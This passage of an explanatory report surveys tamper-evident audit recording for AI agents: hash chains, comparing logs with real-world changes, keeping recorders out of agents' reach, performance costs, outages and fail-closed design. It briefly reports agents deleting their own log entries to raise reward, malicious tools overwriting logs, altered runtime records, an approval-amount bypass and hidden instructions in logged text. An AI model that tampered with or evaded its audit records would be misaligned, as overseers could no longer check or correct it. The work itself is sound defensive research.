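The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree from each batch, which contained 100 events in the main tests. If *M*ₜ is the head of the tree for batch *t*, the recorder computes

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

where *H* is the hash function. It then publishes *R*ₜ, which is only 32 bytes long, on a public blockchain. If somebody deletes a whole batch, the next published value no longer connects to anything in the log. The events themselves stay with the company in encrypted form, and the company can give an auditor the key to a single event.

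Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a blockchain for disputes between companies that have not agreed in advance on a third party to trust. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits.

They tested the recorder by tampering with logs of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last entry, as in the toy example. Adding Merkle trees caught them at all ten. When the researchers created two conflicting histories, each was internally consistent, and only the values on the blockchain revealed the conflict.

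The perfect score covers only events in finished batches, because the test used 10,000 events, a multiple of the 100-event batch size. In ordinary use, up to 99 of the newest events would be in an unfinished batch. The researchers also say that detecting truncation after a break-in requires copies of the log on another machine.

Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The added time is therefore about 27 microseconds, although the paper describes the full 48 as added. When a batch closed, the recorder took about 30 milliseconds to prepare the blockchain transaction. The researchers estimate that publishing the values for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Most of the measurements come from artificial workloads. The only real workload was 38 events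 from a coding agent, which the researchers used to check the overhead.

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder. It protects the events it receives but can't guarantee that every event reaches it. They suggest using special hardware to prove to outsiders that the gateway where the recorder runs is using the published software, unmodified. They have not built this hardware check, which would make the recorder harder, but not impossible, to bypass.

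### Comparing the record with the world

To find an action that nobody recorded, an auditor needs evidence from outside the record. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) turns this idea into a two-way test. Every change in the world must match a record of an approved and executed action, and every such record must match a change in the world.

The test starts with a defined set of things the agent can change, such as the files in a folder. The tester saves their state before the run, *s*₀, and after it, *s*₁, and computes two collections:

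*D* = the changes between *s*₀ and *s*₁

*S* = the actions that the log lists as approved and successfully executed

The run passes if *D* and *S* contain the same operations on the same targets, each the same number of times. Comparing order numbers alone would miss an error if the payment ledger showed two refunds for order 7731 and the log listed one.

Metere shows that a run that passes is free of four failures: a change the agent made without approval, a logged change that never happened, an approved action that failed silently but was logged as successful, and an action on the wrong target, such as order 7713 instead of 7731.

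The test can miss several other failures. It compares operations and targets but not content, so an approved change to the right file passes even if the agent wrote the wrong text. Similarly, a refund of 4,500 dollars instead of 450 would pass unless the tester added amounts to the comparison. An agent that only reads confidential data and sends it elsewhere can also pass, because it changes none of the files in the folder. If another person or program also changes the files, the tester can't tell from *D* who made which changes.

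The test also requires an observer who can see everything the agent might change, which is realistic for a folder or a payment account but not for the whole internet. Someone must have saved the state before the run, and Metere assumes that no attacker has compromised the storage that holds the log. Because the test compares only two moments, it could raise a false alarm when an agent creates and deletes a temporary file and properly logs both actions. The log would then contain two records with no lasting change to match them.

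In 27,000 test runs, the method caught every inserted fault and raised no false alarms. Metere inserted only the four kinds of fault that the test catches by definition, in a folder that the test program could observe completely. The result shows that the program works as designed, but it provides little evidence about how well anyone could observe a real company's systems.

Zhao explains why some outside record is necessary. Suppose the agent sends three approved emails in March. Now suppose it also sends an unapproved fourth, which its log omits. The log, including its signatures and fingerprints, is identical in both cases. Any method that reads only this log must reach the same verdict in both, so it can never safely confirm that the agent sent no unapproved emails.

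Disproving such a claim is easier, because one email that demonstrably came from the agent is enough if a complete list of approvals contains none for it. Zhao's proofs assume that the outside record is accurate and that the audited party cannot alter it. The practical advice is to name a second writer, such as a gateway, for every kind of consequential action and to compare its record with the agent's log regularly.

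When no outside record is complete, auditors can sometimes estimate how much is missing. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) adapts capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one log contains 90 refunds, another contains 80, and 72 appear in both. The first log then contains 90 percent of the refunds in the second. If the logs lose entries independently, the first log also contains about 90 percent of all refunds, so the true total is about 90/0.9 = 100. Together the logs contain 98 different refunds, so about two are in neither.

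The independence assumption is easily broken. In the paper's tests, the estimated range contained the true number about 95 percent of the time when the logs shared exact identifiers, but only 19 percent of the time when the chance of losing an entry depended on the action. A fault in the connection to one tool would cause this kind of loss. In another test, two ordinary monitoring logs gave a correct range for only 10 of 277 runs, and the missing actions could be counted only with a record of the final state. A single trusted counter that numbers every action would make the estimate unnecessary, because its last number is the total.

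### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

Most agent software in 2026 falls well short of these designs. Pirch and colleagues found that most agents keep a simple log file, which malicious skills or tools can overwrite. Log tampering succeeded on three of the four widely used agents they tested: OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw. IronClaw's developers had made security a main design goal.

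In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had an append-only log, but it was written by the agent's own runtime. The other thirteen had no such log. A language model assessed the frameworks from their source code, and a model from another vendor gave the same result for 15 of the 16.

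The same researchers then tested whether a hash chain would help. They modified the runtime of a coding agent so that it wrote false records, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and adding a sentence the model never produced in another 14. All 28 records passed the runtime's own hash-chain check, because nobody had altered them after they were written.

An unmodified agent can also leave a misleading record, even when no attacker is involved. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several, the runtime rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one other reason, 19 of 28 records in one set of runs looked complete but lacked tool calls that the model had made.

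Dai and colleagues found these gaps because their test environment kept a second record, outside the runtime, of the messages to and from the model and the programs that ran. They compared the two records in both directions, much as Metere compares a log with the world. In one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. People who read records from another set without a second source noticed 37 percent of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10 percent of the clean records. The test environment ensured that everything passed through the second recorder, but a company would have to ensure this itself.

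The recorder should therefore be somewhere the agent cannot write. An agent that can write to its own log can damage it by mistake, or because hostile text in a web page has misled it. It may also have a reason to tamper with the log. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* cites cases in which agents deleted their own log entries, without being asked, when doing so raised their reward. Instructions forbidding this are a weak protection because they only influence the model's output, whereas file permissions apply whatever the model produces.

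Security engineers have long followed this principle with human staff. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites two controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, one that divides duties between people and one that protects audit information from unauthorized changes and deletion. For agents, Pirch and colleagues recommend letting only the runtime write to the log, preferably in storage that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The design in *aiAuthZ* goes further by putting the recorder on a separate machine, so the machine running the agent holds no keys.

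The recorder must also observe the agent's actions directly. If it only stores what the agent reports, the agent can still submit a wrong entry, even though it can't change earlier ones. A gateway avoids this by recording the call itself.

How much separation the shop needs depends on whom it has reason to distrust. A recorder under a separate account is probably enough to protect the log from the agent's mistakes, but not from an administrator who controls both accounts. To guard against that administrator, the shop would have to deposit fingerprints of the log outside the company. In a dispute with customer 5512 over whether the shop ever sent the 450 dollars, the payment service's own ledger is still better evidence than a log protected in either way.

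## What recording costs a running system

Moving the recorder to a separate machine protects the log from the agent, but adds a machine and a network connection that can slow down or fail. Recording can reduce operational stability by making a system less available, slower to respond and less predictable, even when the recorder works as intended.

### Time per action

Nian and colleagues timed 1,000 consecutive tool calls through their gateway, Aegis. The gateway added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent of calls. A model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay is less than 1 percent of even a 1-second response. *Aegis OS* (2026), which describes a different system with a similar name, covers 52 real sessions of coding agents with 28,087 tool calls, or about 540 per session. A gateway that added 8.3 milliseconds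 per call would lengthen such a session by about 4.5 seconds.

The figure for Aegis includes the time taken to send the call to the gateway, classify it and check the policy. Recording is probably a small part of it. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) breaks down a similar median delay of 12.4 milliseconds, with 6.8 spent on policy evaluation and 1.2 on hashing and writing the record. In *Governed MCP* (2026), a language model takes about 358 milliseconds to judge each call, while adding the log entry takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond.

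However, that entry is written only to memory. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports that an audit write takes about 0.05 milliseconds in memory and 6.34 milliseconds in a product that writes to a database.

*Mandato* (2026) proposes that for 95 percent of calls, the delay should be no more than 5 percent of the tool's median running time. Aegis added up to 14.7 milliseconds for 95 percent of calls, so it would meet this target only for tools that take at least 294 milliseconds. It would miss the target for a fast database lookup, although the user would hardly notice the delay next to the model's own. Slower checks are more of a problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) predicts that checks that consider an action's purpose and context will take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 300 milliseconds each, they would add 2 minutes and 42 seconds over 540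 calls.

### Why safe storage is slow

When a program saves a log entry, the operating system usually keeps it in memory, reports success and writes it to disk later. If the power fails before then, the entry is lost. To avoid this, the program can force the write, which means waiting until the disk confirms it has the data.

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how saving records to disk affects throughput, using a prototype that checks requests against a policy and issues a signed receipt for each decision. The receipt shows whether the record has reached the disk. The prototype handled about 27,193 requests per second when it left the records in memory, and about 242 when it forced them to disk one at a time.

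At 242 forced writes per second, each write takes about 4 milliseconds. Adding workers doesn't increase throughput, because the entries must stay in order and only one worker can write at a time. With one, four and eight workers, throughput stayed near 243 writes per second, while the median wait rose from 4 to 16 to 32 milliseconds. Cryptography was much faster. Building and signing a Merkle tree over 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds, or about a thousandth of a millisecond per record, and the prototype can do this later without holding up other work.

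The speed of forced writes varies greatly between machines. *No Decision Without a Record* reports 7,696 per second on another laptop, but only when writing plain lines without a chain or signature. The full system tested in the paper sustained about 58 decisions per second for one customer and spent more time on database round trips and other processing than on disk writes.

Even 242 entries per second is enough for most companies. If each agent makes a tool call every five seconds, that rate covers about 1,200 agents working at once. A gateway that serves many companies could still reach the limit.

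The usual remedy is group commit, in which the recorder collects entries that arrive close together and forces them to disk in one write. If 50 entries share each 4-millisecond write, the recorder could in principle store about 12,000 per second. Each agent still waits for its own entry to reach the disk, so a crash loses nothing that the recorder has confirmed. But the recorder may hold an entry until others arrive, and one failed write delays 50 agents.

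Asynchronous commit avoids the wait by confirming entries before they are on disk. In five test runs with this setting, *No Decision Without a Record* found that database crashes lost seven decisions clients had already received. The database's documentation warns against the setting if a client will act on the confirmation outside the database, as an agent does when it pays a refund.

### How much there is to store and read

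Suppose a company runs 100 coding agents, and each completes one session of 540 tool calls a day, 250 days a year. At 10 kilobytes per call, including arguments and results, the year's log of 13.5 million calls would take up 135 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop.

It becomes much larger if the recorder saves every prompt in full, because the runtime sends the whole list of messages back to the model at each step. If each step adds 10 kilobytes, the new text in a session comes to 5.4 megabytes, but the prompts come to

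10 kB × (1 + 2 + … + 540) = 10 kB × (540 × 541)/2 ≈ 1.46 GB

Over the year, that is about 36.5 terabytes instead of 135 gigabytes. The real difference would be smaller, because models limit prompt length and agents shorten old messages. The recorder can preserve the same information by saving each message once and listing which messages each prompt contained.

Reviewers' time is a tighter limit than storage. A reviewer who spends one minute on each entry can read 120,000 entries in a 2,000-hour working year. If one call in 10,000 were harmful, the log would contain 1,350 harmful calls a year, and a reviewer choosing entries at random would see about 12 of them. *Aegis OS* includes counts of different kinds of action, which show how much a reviewer gains by choosing which kinds to read.

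| What the reviewer reads | Entries per year | Share one person can read |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 13.5 million | 0.9% |
| Shell commands | 5.3 million | 2.3% |
| File edits | 1.8 million | 6.5% |
| Approvals of escalated requests | 99,000 | All |

The last row is the least certain because it comes from 15 approvals in five sessions that the system's developers ran. A reviewer who read only the approvals would also miss any harmful action that the rules allowed without approval. Shell commands are hard to sort automatically because 39 percent of those in the 52 sessions combined several commands or contained a short script.

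### When the recorder causes the failure

Audit logging contributed to a major outage on May 12, 2026, at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. While dealing with an earlier incident, engineers had postponed jobs that process audit events, which are records of what users do. According to GitLab's *2026-05-12* (2026), these jobs accumulated until they filled the memory of the machines that managed the company's job queue. Several machines failed, and users had trouble logging in, running tests and reaching their code. The backlog grew to more than 12 million jobs.

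A week later, engineers postponed audit jobs again. According to GitLab's *Incident Review* (2026), this seems to have made the queue generate more of them, at hundreds per second instead of about 20. About half of the jobs lacked the field showing which group of users they came from, so the engineers had difficulty finding the source of the surge. They discarded the jobs to keep GitLab's main service running, and all customers who streamed audit events lost about three hours of records. GitLab's *2026-03-09* (2026) reports that about ten weeks earlier, in March, staff had also disabled audit streaming to relieve an overloaded queue and keep the main service running.

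Monitoring tools can cause similar failures. On December 11, 2024, OpenAI installed a new service to collect measurements from its server clusters. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* explains that the service made every server send resource-intensive requests to the software that manages its cluster. Thousands of servers did this at once and overwhelmed the software, leaving OpenAI's products unavailable or badly degraded for more than four hours. Engineers had tested the service on a cluster too small to show the problem. They identified the cause within minutes, but they needed the overloaded software to remove the service.

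Logs can also fill a disk that other programs need. Stellar Index (2026), a small online service, reports that a full disk prevented a logger from rotating its files, and the logger then wrote error messages about the failure at roughly 3.8 gigabytes per minute. The full disk crashed a separate database twice. That database kept its data on another disk with plenty of space, but it could not run without writing its own log. Some products stop deliberately, such as IBM's DataPower Gateway, which shuts down all its services when space for the audit log runs low.

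A recorder can even block the program it records. Many programs send their log lines through a pipe, a channel of limited size, to a second program that sends them to storage. If the storage is unreachable, the pipe fills up and the first program has to wait to write another line. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, warns that this may make an application unresponsive. AWS now defaults to another method, which keeps the lines in memory so that the application can continue, but loses lines once this memory is full. A shop that accepts the default keeps its refund agent running, but may lose the entry for a payment.

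Logging software can have security flaws too. In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a logging library that many Java programs used. The library treated certain expressions in logged text as instructions. An attacker could type one into an ordinary form and, once the program logged it, make the server download and run the attacker's code. Agents constantly log text from strangers, such as emails and web pages, and a language model that reviews the log may follow instructions hidden in that text.

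Finally, recording can change the behavior it is supposed to capture. The Therac-25's typing fault occurred only if the operator made a correction within about eight seconds, so a recorder that slowed the screen might have hidden it. A short delay can also determine which of two agents reaches a shared budget first. Asking an agent to keep its own log probably has a larger effect, because the request and the entries become part of the model's input, which an external recorder leaves unchanged.

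### Personal data in the record

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose (data minimization) and to delete or anonymize it when they no longer need it. But an investigator can't know in advance which details will matter. The shop needs customer 5512's message only to handle the refund, but if the message contained a hidden instruction that misled the agent, it would be the most important evidence.

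Redaction replaces names, card numbers and similar details with placeholders. An auditor can still check the 200-dollar rule, but if every customer becomes "customer", the auditor can't see that five refunds went to the same person. Giving each customer a consistent code preserves that pattern, although anyone who can match codes to names can still identify people.

Selective recording leaves out classes of events, such as every action that only reads data. This saves the most space and exposes the least personal information, but nobody can recover the missing entries. If the log omits reads and confidential data leaks, an investigator won't be able to find out from the log exactly what the agent read.

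Another option is to store a fingerprint instead of the text, as Beshane's prototype does with prompts. An auditor can check the recipient's copy of an email against the fingerprint, but can't recover the email from the fingerprint if nobody kept a copy. In *CATP* (2026), the program that verifies an agent's authorization checks the full action as well as its fingerprint, so somebody must have kept the action.

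Fingerprints also don't hide short or predictable content, as Beshane points out. A refund of up to $10,000 has only a million possible values in cents, and a computer can calculate the fingerprints of all of them almost instantly. The operator can prevent this by adding a secret random value to the content before hashing it.

Keeping the facts a rule depended on may be better. *A Policy Profile for Croissant* (2026) describes a system that controls access to datasets and stores each condition with its expected and observed values. For the refund, these would be a limit of 200 dollars, an amount of 450 dollars and approval A-12. A later reader can use these values to check the decision without the customer's message, even against a newer rule. The method works only for conditions someone chose to record, and the system reports what share of old decisions it can't recheck.

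An operator also has to decide how long to keep the full text. A 90-day limit would have been too short to catch Anthropic's January 2026 incident, which the company found about seven months later, and only because it still had the transcript.

### What an operator can leave out

Operators can save most of the space and waiting time by using separate rules for actions that change something and actions that don't. For run 88, the shop might choose these settings.

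| Entry | Force to disk before continuing? | Keep long term | Delete early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request arrives | No | Customer code, time, fingerprint of the message | Text of the message |
| 2. Agent reads the order | No | Order number and version | Copy of the order |
| 3. Supervisor approves | Yes | Amount, rule, supervisor, approval number | Nothing |
| 4. Agent pays | Yes, before and after the payment | Arguments, approval number, result, software versions | Repeated copies of the prompt |
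| 5. Agent writes to memory | Yes | Full text of the note, run number | Nothing |

The shop should keep entry 5 for as long as the agent can use the note, even if it deletes other records from the same day. Deleting the customer's message is the riskiest, because an investigator could no longer check it for hidden instructions. The shop could keep its text until the payment can no longer be disputed.

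Reading confidential data needs as much care as making a payment, because a leak can begin with a read. The shop can't safely discard shell command entries by tool name, so it would need a recorder that captures each command's effects.

The table requires four forced writes. On Beshane's machine, they would add about 16 milliseconds to a run that lasted seven and a half minutes, nearly all of which the agent spent waiting for the supervisor.

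## Whether a system should stop when it cannot record

In run 88, the shop's agent waits for the disk to confirm a record before it pays the 450-dollar refund. If the disk fails at that moment, the agent can't record the payment, though the supervisor has approved it and the customer is waiting. The agent could reasonably delay the payment, because a refund can wait an hour. A vehicle on a motorway or the controller of a chemical reactor can't stop so easily.

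A system is fail-closed if it refuses to act when a check or a record is unavailable, and fail-open if it acts anyway. In degraded operation, it keeps some functions and suspends others. For example, the refund agent could continue answering questions about orders but make no payments. A system that continues to act can also leave a gap marker, an entry showing that an action ran without the normal record or decision. The system needs somewhere else to write the marker while the main recorder is down, such as a file on another disk.

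### The arguments on each side

The main argument for stopping is that nobody can properly check or repair an unrecorded action. If the agent pays 40 refunds during an outage, the payment service's ledger will show the amounts, but the shop may never learn which refunds a supervisor had approved or which depended on a misleading note in the agent's memory.

Letting a system continue when it cannot record also gives people a reason to disable the recorder. HashiCorp's Vault is a program that stores passwords and keys for other software. *Audit devices*, part of its documentation, warns that ignoring audit failures "opens an avenue for attack". Vault therefore answers a request only if at least one of its recorders can save an entry.

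An operator can't avoid the choice by recording in the background. Beshane argues that if a system permits an action at time *A* and finishes saving the record at a later time *S*, a crash between the two leaves a permitted action with no record. Neither a queue nor a signature removes that interval. An operator who wants to guarantee a record of every action must make each action wait until its record is saved, and if the record never reaches the disk, the action never runs. Beshane's prototype stops after a failed write, because carrying on would leave a gap in the numbering of its entries.

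The argument for continuing is that stopping can itself do harm, and that a fail-closed system stops whenever its recorder fails. HashiCorp's *Recover from a blocked audit scenario while using local syslog socket* shows that the cause can be small. The system log rejected an entry with the error "message too long", and Vault stopped accepting requests and configuration commands. Nothing suggests that this was an attack, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness. If the shop's recorder rejected long entries and its agent stopped after every rejection, a customer could halt all refunds by pasting in a very long message.

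HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* advises Vault operators to run more than one recorder. This helps when a recorder returns an error, since Vault needs only one successful write. But if a recorder hangs, Vault waits for it, even when another recorder works. A second recorder on an unreliable network could therefore make Vault less available. A time limit on each write would turn a hang into an ordinary error.

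### Standards disagree about the default

NIST's control on audit failures, AU-5, lets the organization choose its response. According to the guidance reproduced by CSF Tools, after the required alert the organization may overwrite the oldest records, shut the system down or stop generating records. Overwriting preserves the newest evidence, stopping the recorder preserves the oldest, and shutting down preserves both but ends the service.

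An optional addition, AU-5(4), is stricter. It requires a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a degraded mode with limited functions, unless the organization has another way to record. The organization still chooses which failures trigger this response, because continuing operations is important, according to older NIST guidance reproduced by STIG Viewer. None of NIST's baselines includes AU-5(4). The baseline for high-impact systems adds only a warning before storage runs out and real-time alerts about failures. Under NIST's more general control on fail-safe behavior, the steps after an alert may include doing nothing, according to Open Security Architecture's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures*.

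The US Department of Defense does set defaults, which differ by type of product. ATO Pathways, a compliance website, lists them together.

| Type of system | Response when recording fails |
|---|---|
| Operating systems | Shut down by default, unless availability is an overriding concern |
| Databases | Shut down by default or offer shutdown as a setting; also offer a setting that overwrites the oldest records |
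| Application servers | Shut down by default, with the same exception; some must switch to another machine |
| Firewalls | Store entries locally while the central log server is unreachable |
| Intrusion detection | Overwrite the oldest records when storage is full, and continue |

Some of these differences come from the type of failure, because losing contact with a central server is less serious than losing all storage. The rule for intrusion detection also makes sense because, if a full disk shut the detector down, an intruder could disable it by generating enough log entries.

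Industrial control systems, by contrast, keep running by default when they cannot record. Part 3-3 of IEC 62443, a series of security standards for these systems, requires a system to alert staff when audit processing fails and to prevent the loss of essential services and functions. This requirement applies at all four of the standard's security levels. *UR E27* (2023), a rule from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), applies it to computers on ships. The rule also forbids security measures that cause a loss of safety, control or monitoring functions with consequences for health, safety or the environment, so a ship's engine controller that shut down because its log was full would violate it.

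Stopping a system safely may take more than cutting its power. A heater may be safest without power, but a cooling valve may be safest left in its last position. IACS requires that if an attack makes normal operation impossible, the system can set its outputs to a state chosen in advance, which can be unpowered, the last known value, or a fixed value.

IEC 62443 lets manufacturers decide which functions are essential. In its documentation, the Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP), a project that maintains Linux for industrial equipment, lists audit logs first among its essential functions. Taken literally, this means its users must prevent the loss of audit logging when audit logging fails, which only a backup recorder could do. *Response to audit processing failure* (Hsiao and Wu, 2022), a draft guideline for the same platform, lists the responses that Linux's audit program offers for a full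 disk, from ignoring the problem to halting the machine. The sample configuration only writes a warning to the system log, which may be on the full disk.

### Saving the decision before answering

Animesh Shaw tested a fail-closed design in *No Decision Without a Record*, published in November 2026. The system, Oathpost, checks an agent's tool calls against a company's policy. Before the agent runs a tool, a client library requests permission from a decision service. The service evaluates the policy, adds its decision to the customer's hash chain and waits until the database has saved the entry before building an answer. If any step fails, the service returns an error instead of a decision.

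When the client library cannot record a tool call, its response depends on a setting for the agent's role. It blocks the call under the fail-closed setting, and under the fail-open setting it saves a gap marker to local disk and runs the tool.

Shaw breaks "complete" down into five properties that a program can check.

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Answer recorded | Every decision a client received has exactly one record, with the same outcome |
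| Single record | No request has more than one decision record |
| No phantom record | Every decision record belongs to a request that a client sent |
| Chain intact | The numbering has no gaps and every fingerprint matches |
| Fail mode honored | A fail-closed agent runs a tool only after a recorded permission, and a fail-open agent always leaves a decision record or a gap marker |

Nobody can check the first property from the chain alone, because a chain that has lost its newest entries still passes verification. So Shaw's test program kept its own list of what each client had received and compared it with the chain after each run.

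Shaw tested 13 kinds of fault. Seven affected the database: shutting it down, killing it, freezing it, cutting its network connection in two ways, and slowing the connection by two amounts. The other six were filling the storage for the records, killing the decision service, and killing or freezing either the policy engine or the store that holds counters such as rate limits. Shaw ran each fault five times and did five runs without a fault, for a total of 70. Each run lasted 75 seconds at 30 requests per second, and most faults lasted from the 20th second to the 40th.

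| What the client received | Requests | Requests with a decision record |
|---|---|---|
| A decision | 125,112 | 125,112 |
| A refusal | 29,166 | 1 |
| No answer | 1,668 | 287 |
| Total | 155,946 | 125,400 |

No returned decision was missing, none appeared twice, and no record lacked a request. All 70 chains verified.

A result of zero losses would mean little if the test program couldn't detect a loss. The five extra runs with asynchronous commit tested whether it could. They lost seven decisions, and the program found at least one missing decision in each run, although every chain still verified.

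### Why "recorded" does not mean "executed"

Even with this guarantee, the chain can contain a permission for an action that never ran. For 287 of the unanswered requests, the service had saved a decision that the client never received. Another 4,548 decisions, 3.6 percent of those returned, arrived more than two seconds after the request, when Oathpost's client library would already have stopped waiting.

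No design can remove this mismatch entirely, because a service can't save the decision and inform the client in a single step over an unreliable network. If the service had crashed after permitting the 450-dollar refund but before answering, a fail-closed agent would not have paid. An auditor who added up the permitted refunds would then get a total 450 dollars too high. The payment service's ledger would show the difference.

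Shaw checked the fail-mode property separately, by running 17,810 calls through the real client library and killing the database, the decision service or the counter store. No fail-closed agent ran a tool without a recorded permission. Every call that a fail-open agent ran left a decision record or a gap marker, and 65 calls left both. For those 65, the service took too long, so the client library wrote a marker and ran the tool, and the service also recorded a decision. Anyone who counted checked and unchecked actions separately would count these calls twice. Shaw suggests two untested remedies. The client could send its deadline with each request, so that the service refuses once the deadline has passed. Each marker could also identify the decision that the client stopped waiting for.

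The same experiment gives a good example of degraded operation. When the counter store failed, the service refused fail-closed agents but still answered fail-open ones, without applying the rules that needed counters. It recorded 2,118 decisions with those rules marked "not evaluated" rather than falsely marked as passed, so a later reader can tell that the checks never ran.

### The cost and the limits of the experiment

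For one customer, the service handled a median of up to 58.5 decisions per second while answering 99 percent of requests within half a second. In the worst of five repetitions, it handled only 19.4. The median rate is enough for about 290 agents if each makes a tool call every five seconds. Each customer has a separate chain, so four customers together completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one when the system was saturated.

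Each new entry locks the customer's chain for about 13 milliseconds while the service makes several exchanges with the database, so a more distant database slows recording considerably. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each exchange, the service delivered about one decision per second, while requests arrived at 30 per second. A fail-closed system can therefore stop most of its work when its recorder is slow but still working.

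Shaw ran everything on one laptop that was also in ordinary use. The faults stopped programs but never cut the power, and the tests did not include a malicious operator trying to delete the newest entries before a signed checkpoint covered them. Shaw built both the system and the program that checked it. The deliberately weakened runs tested only whether that program could detect missing decisions.

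The number of requests also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Records are mainly at risk when a fault begins or ends, and most faults occurred only five times. A fault that lost a record in 45 percent of its occurrences would still lose none in five occurrences about 5 percent of the time. The order of operations is a better reason to trust the design, because the service has no answer to send until the database confirms the entry.

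The protection also depends on changing Oathpost's default setting, which is fail-open. If a company leaves it unchanged, its agents will act without permission during an outage. The experiment measured whether the records were complete, but not whether refusing requests did any harm. The service refused 19 percent of all requests, and in a real company some of those refusals would have left customers without refunds or staff without the data they needed.

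### Designs that choose differently

Tracekit, another recorder for agents, lets the operator choose a response for each class of tool. According to Shaw, when the program that signs its records is unreachable, Tracekit blocks fail-closed tools but lets fail-open tools run, and the signing program later adds a signed record of the gap. The shop could use this to block refunds but allow order lookups. Tracekit's developers killed its process 30 times in each recording mode without losing a confirmed entry. They acknowledge that this test can't reveal losses from delayed disk writes, probably because the operating system still holds the data after a process dies.

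*Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that can block an agent's action, with two possible arrangements. In the first, a proxy between the agent and its tools forwards a call only after Janus has written the decision to a signed log, so if Janus can't write the entry, the tool never receives the call. In the second, the agent's own program runs the action after Janus has recorded a permission. Here Janus relies on the program to comply, and a program that ignored a refusal could still carry out the action.

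Arslan killed the log writer and let it recover 81,033 times over 72 hours, and found no integrity violation. With one request at a time and an empty log, the checks and the record added a median of 5.39 milliseconds. With 256 requests at a time, the delay rose to 65.9 milliseconds, well above the 25-millisecond target. In another test, a copy of the log took over after the original writer was killed, and one of 40 confirmed writes was missing. Saving an entry on one machine is therefore not enough if the company recovers from another. To prevent such losses, the system would have to wait until the copy also had the entry, which would add to the delay.

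While designing an experiment, Arslan also found that Janus could apply an approval to the wrong amount. The software tied an approval to an attempt, not to the details of the proposal, so an agent could obtain approval for 100 and then change the amount to 1,000,000. The entries were all in order, and the audit program accepted them. Arslan fixed the fault, but later reviews found five ways around the fix, and a further change closed them. A fail-closed recorder would not have prevented the fault, because recording worked throughout.

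*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) takes the opposite approach and always lets the agent continue after an error in the recorder. It records agent runs so that people can inspect, compare and replay them, and it counts the entries it drops in a separate file, which the record's fingerprints also cover. A count is less useful than a gap marker because it gives the number of missing entries but not the actions they described. In strict mode, NovaFabric does not start a recording that overlaps with another.

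When NovaFabric replays a saved run, however, it is fail-closed by default and stops if the program makes a call for which it has no recorded response. This difference makes sense because nobody is waiting for a replay, and continuing might send a real email or payment. During the original run, stopping could interrupt work that someone depends on, and NovaFabric was never meant to determine which actions are safe. Draft internet standards for agent records differ in a similar way. Some require a record before a risky action, while one advises that software that only observes should fail open.

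### A rule for deciding

An operator can weigh the two kinds of harm with a simple rule, which is to stop if

*p* × Δ*H* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance of a harmful action while the recorder is down, and Δ*H* is the extra damage that action would do because nobody recorded it. *C* is the loss from stopping for the same period, minus the harm the agent would be expected to do in that time even with a working recorder. The left side counts only the extra damage because the operator accepted the ordinary risk when it deployed the agent.

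Suppose the chance of a harmful action is 1 percent per hour, and stopping for an hour costs $2,000. If concealment would add $40,000 to the damage, the expected extra harm is 0.01 × $40,000 = $400, and the operator should continue. If it would add $900,000, the expected extra harm is $9,000, and the operator should stop. The two options cost the same when concealment would add $200,000.

The calculation assumes that the recorder failed by chance. Suppose instead that there is a probability *q* that an attacker disabled it, and that an attacker would certainly cause harm within the hour. The chance of a harmful action becomes

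*p* = *q* + 0.01 × (1 − *q*)

With $40,000 of extra damage, the operator should stop once *p* exceeds 5 percent, which happens when *q* exceeds about 4 percent. So even a slight suspicion of an attack can reverse the decision. In the first minutes of an outage, an operator often can't rule out an attack, especially if the agent reads messages from strangers.

The length of the outage can matter too. If the $2,000 is a one-time cost of restarting and waiting costs nothing more, the expected harm of $400 per hour equals that cost after five hours. In that case, an operator who expects a longer outage should stop at once.

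The following table applies the rule to a payment agent, a vehicle and a chemical plant, with invented figures.

| Decision | Chance of a harmful action | Extra damage if unrecorded | Expected extra harm | Cost of stopping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent, next hour | 1 in 100 | $40,000 | $400 | $100 | Stop |
| Vehicle at speed, ten minutes to the next exit | 1 in 1,000,000 | $20 million | $20 | $500 | Continue |
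| Parked vehicle, next trip of 100 minutes | 1 in 100,000 | $20 million | $200 | $100 | Don't start |
| Plant controller, next hour | 1 in 1,000 | $5 million | $5,000 | $500,000 | Continue |
| Agent that tunes the plant, next hour | 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $1,000 | $300 | Stop |

The refund agent should stop even though concealment adds only $40,000 to the damage, because delaying refunds for an hour costs the shop very little. If the agent saved each payment's amount and approval number to a backup file on another disk, the extra damage might fall to $5,000. The expected extra harm would be $50, and the agent could continue. The backup would have to work when the main recorder doesn't, so the two shouldn't share a disk, a password or a network connection.

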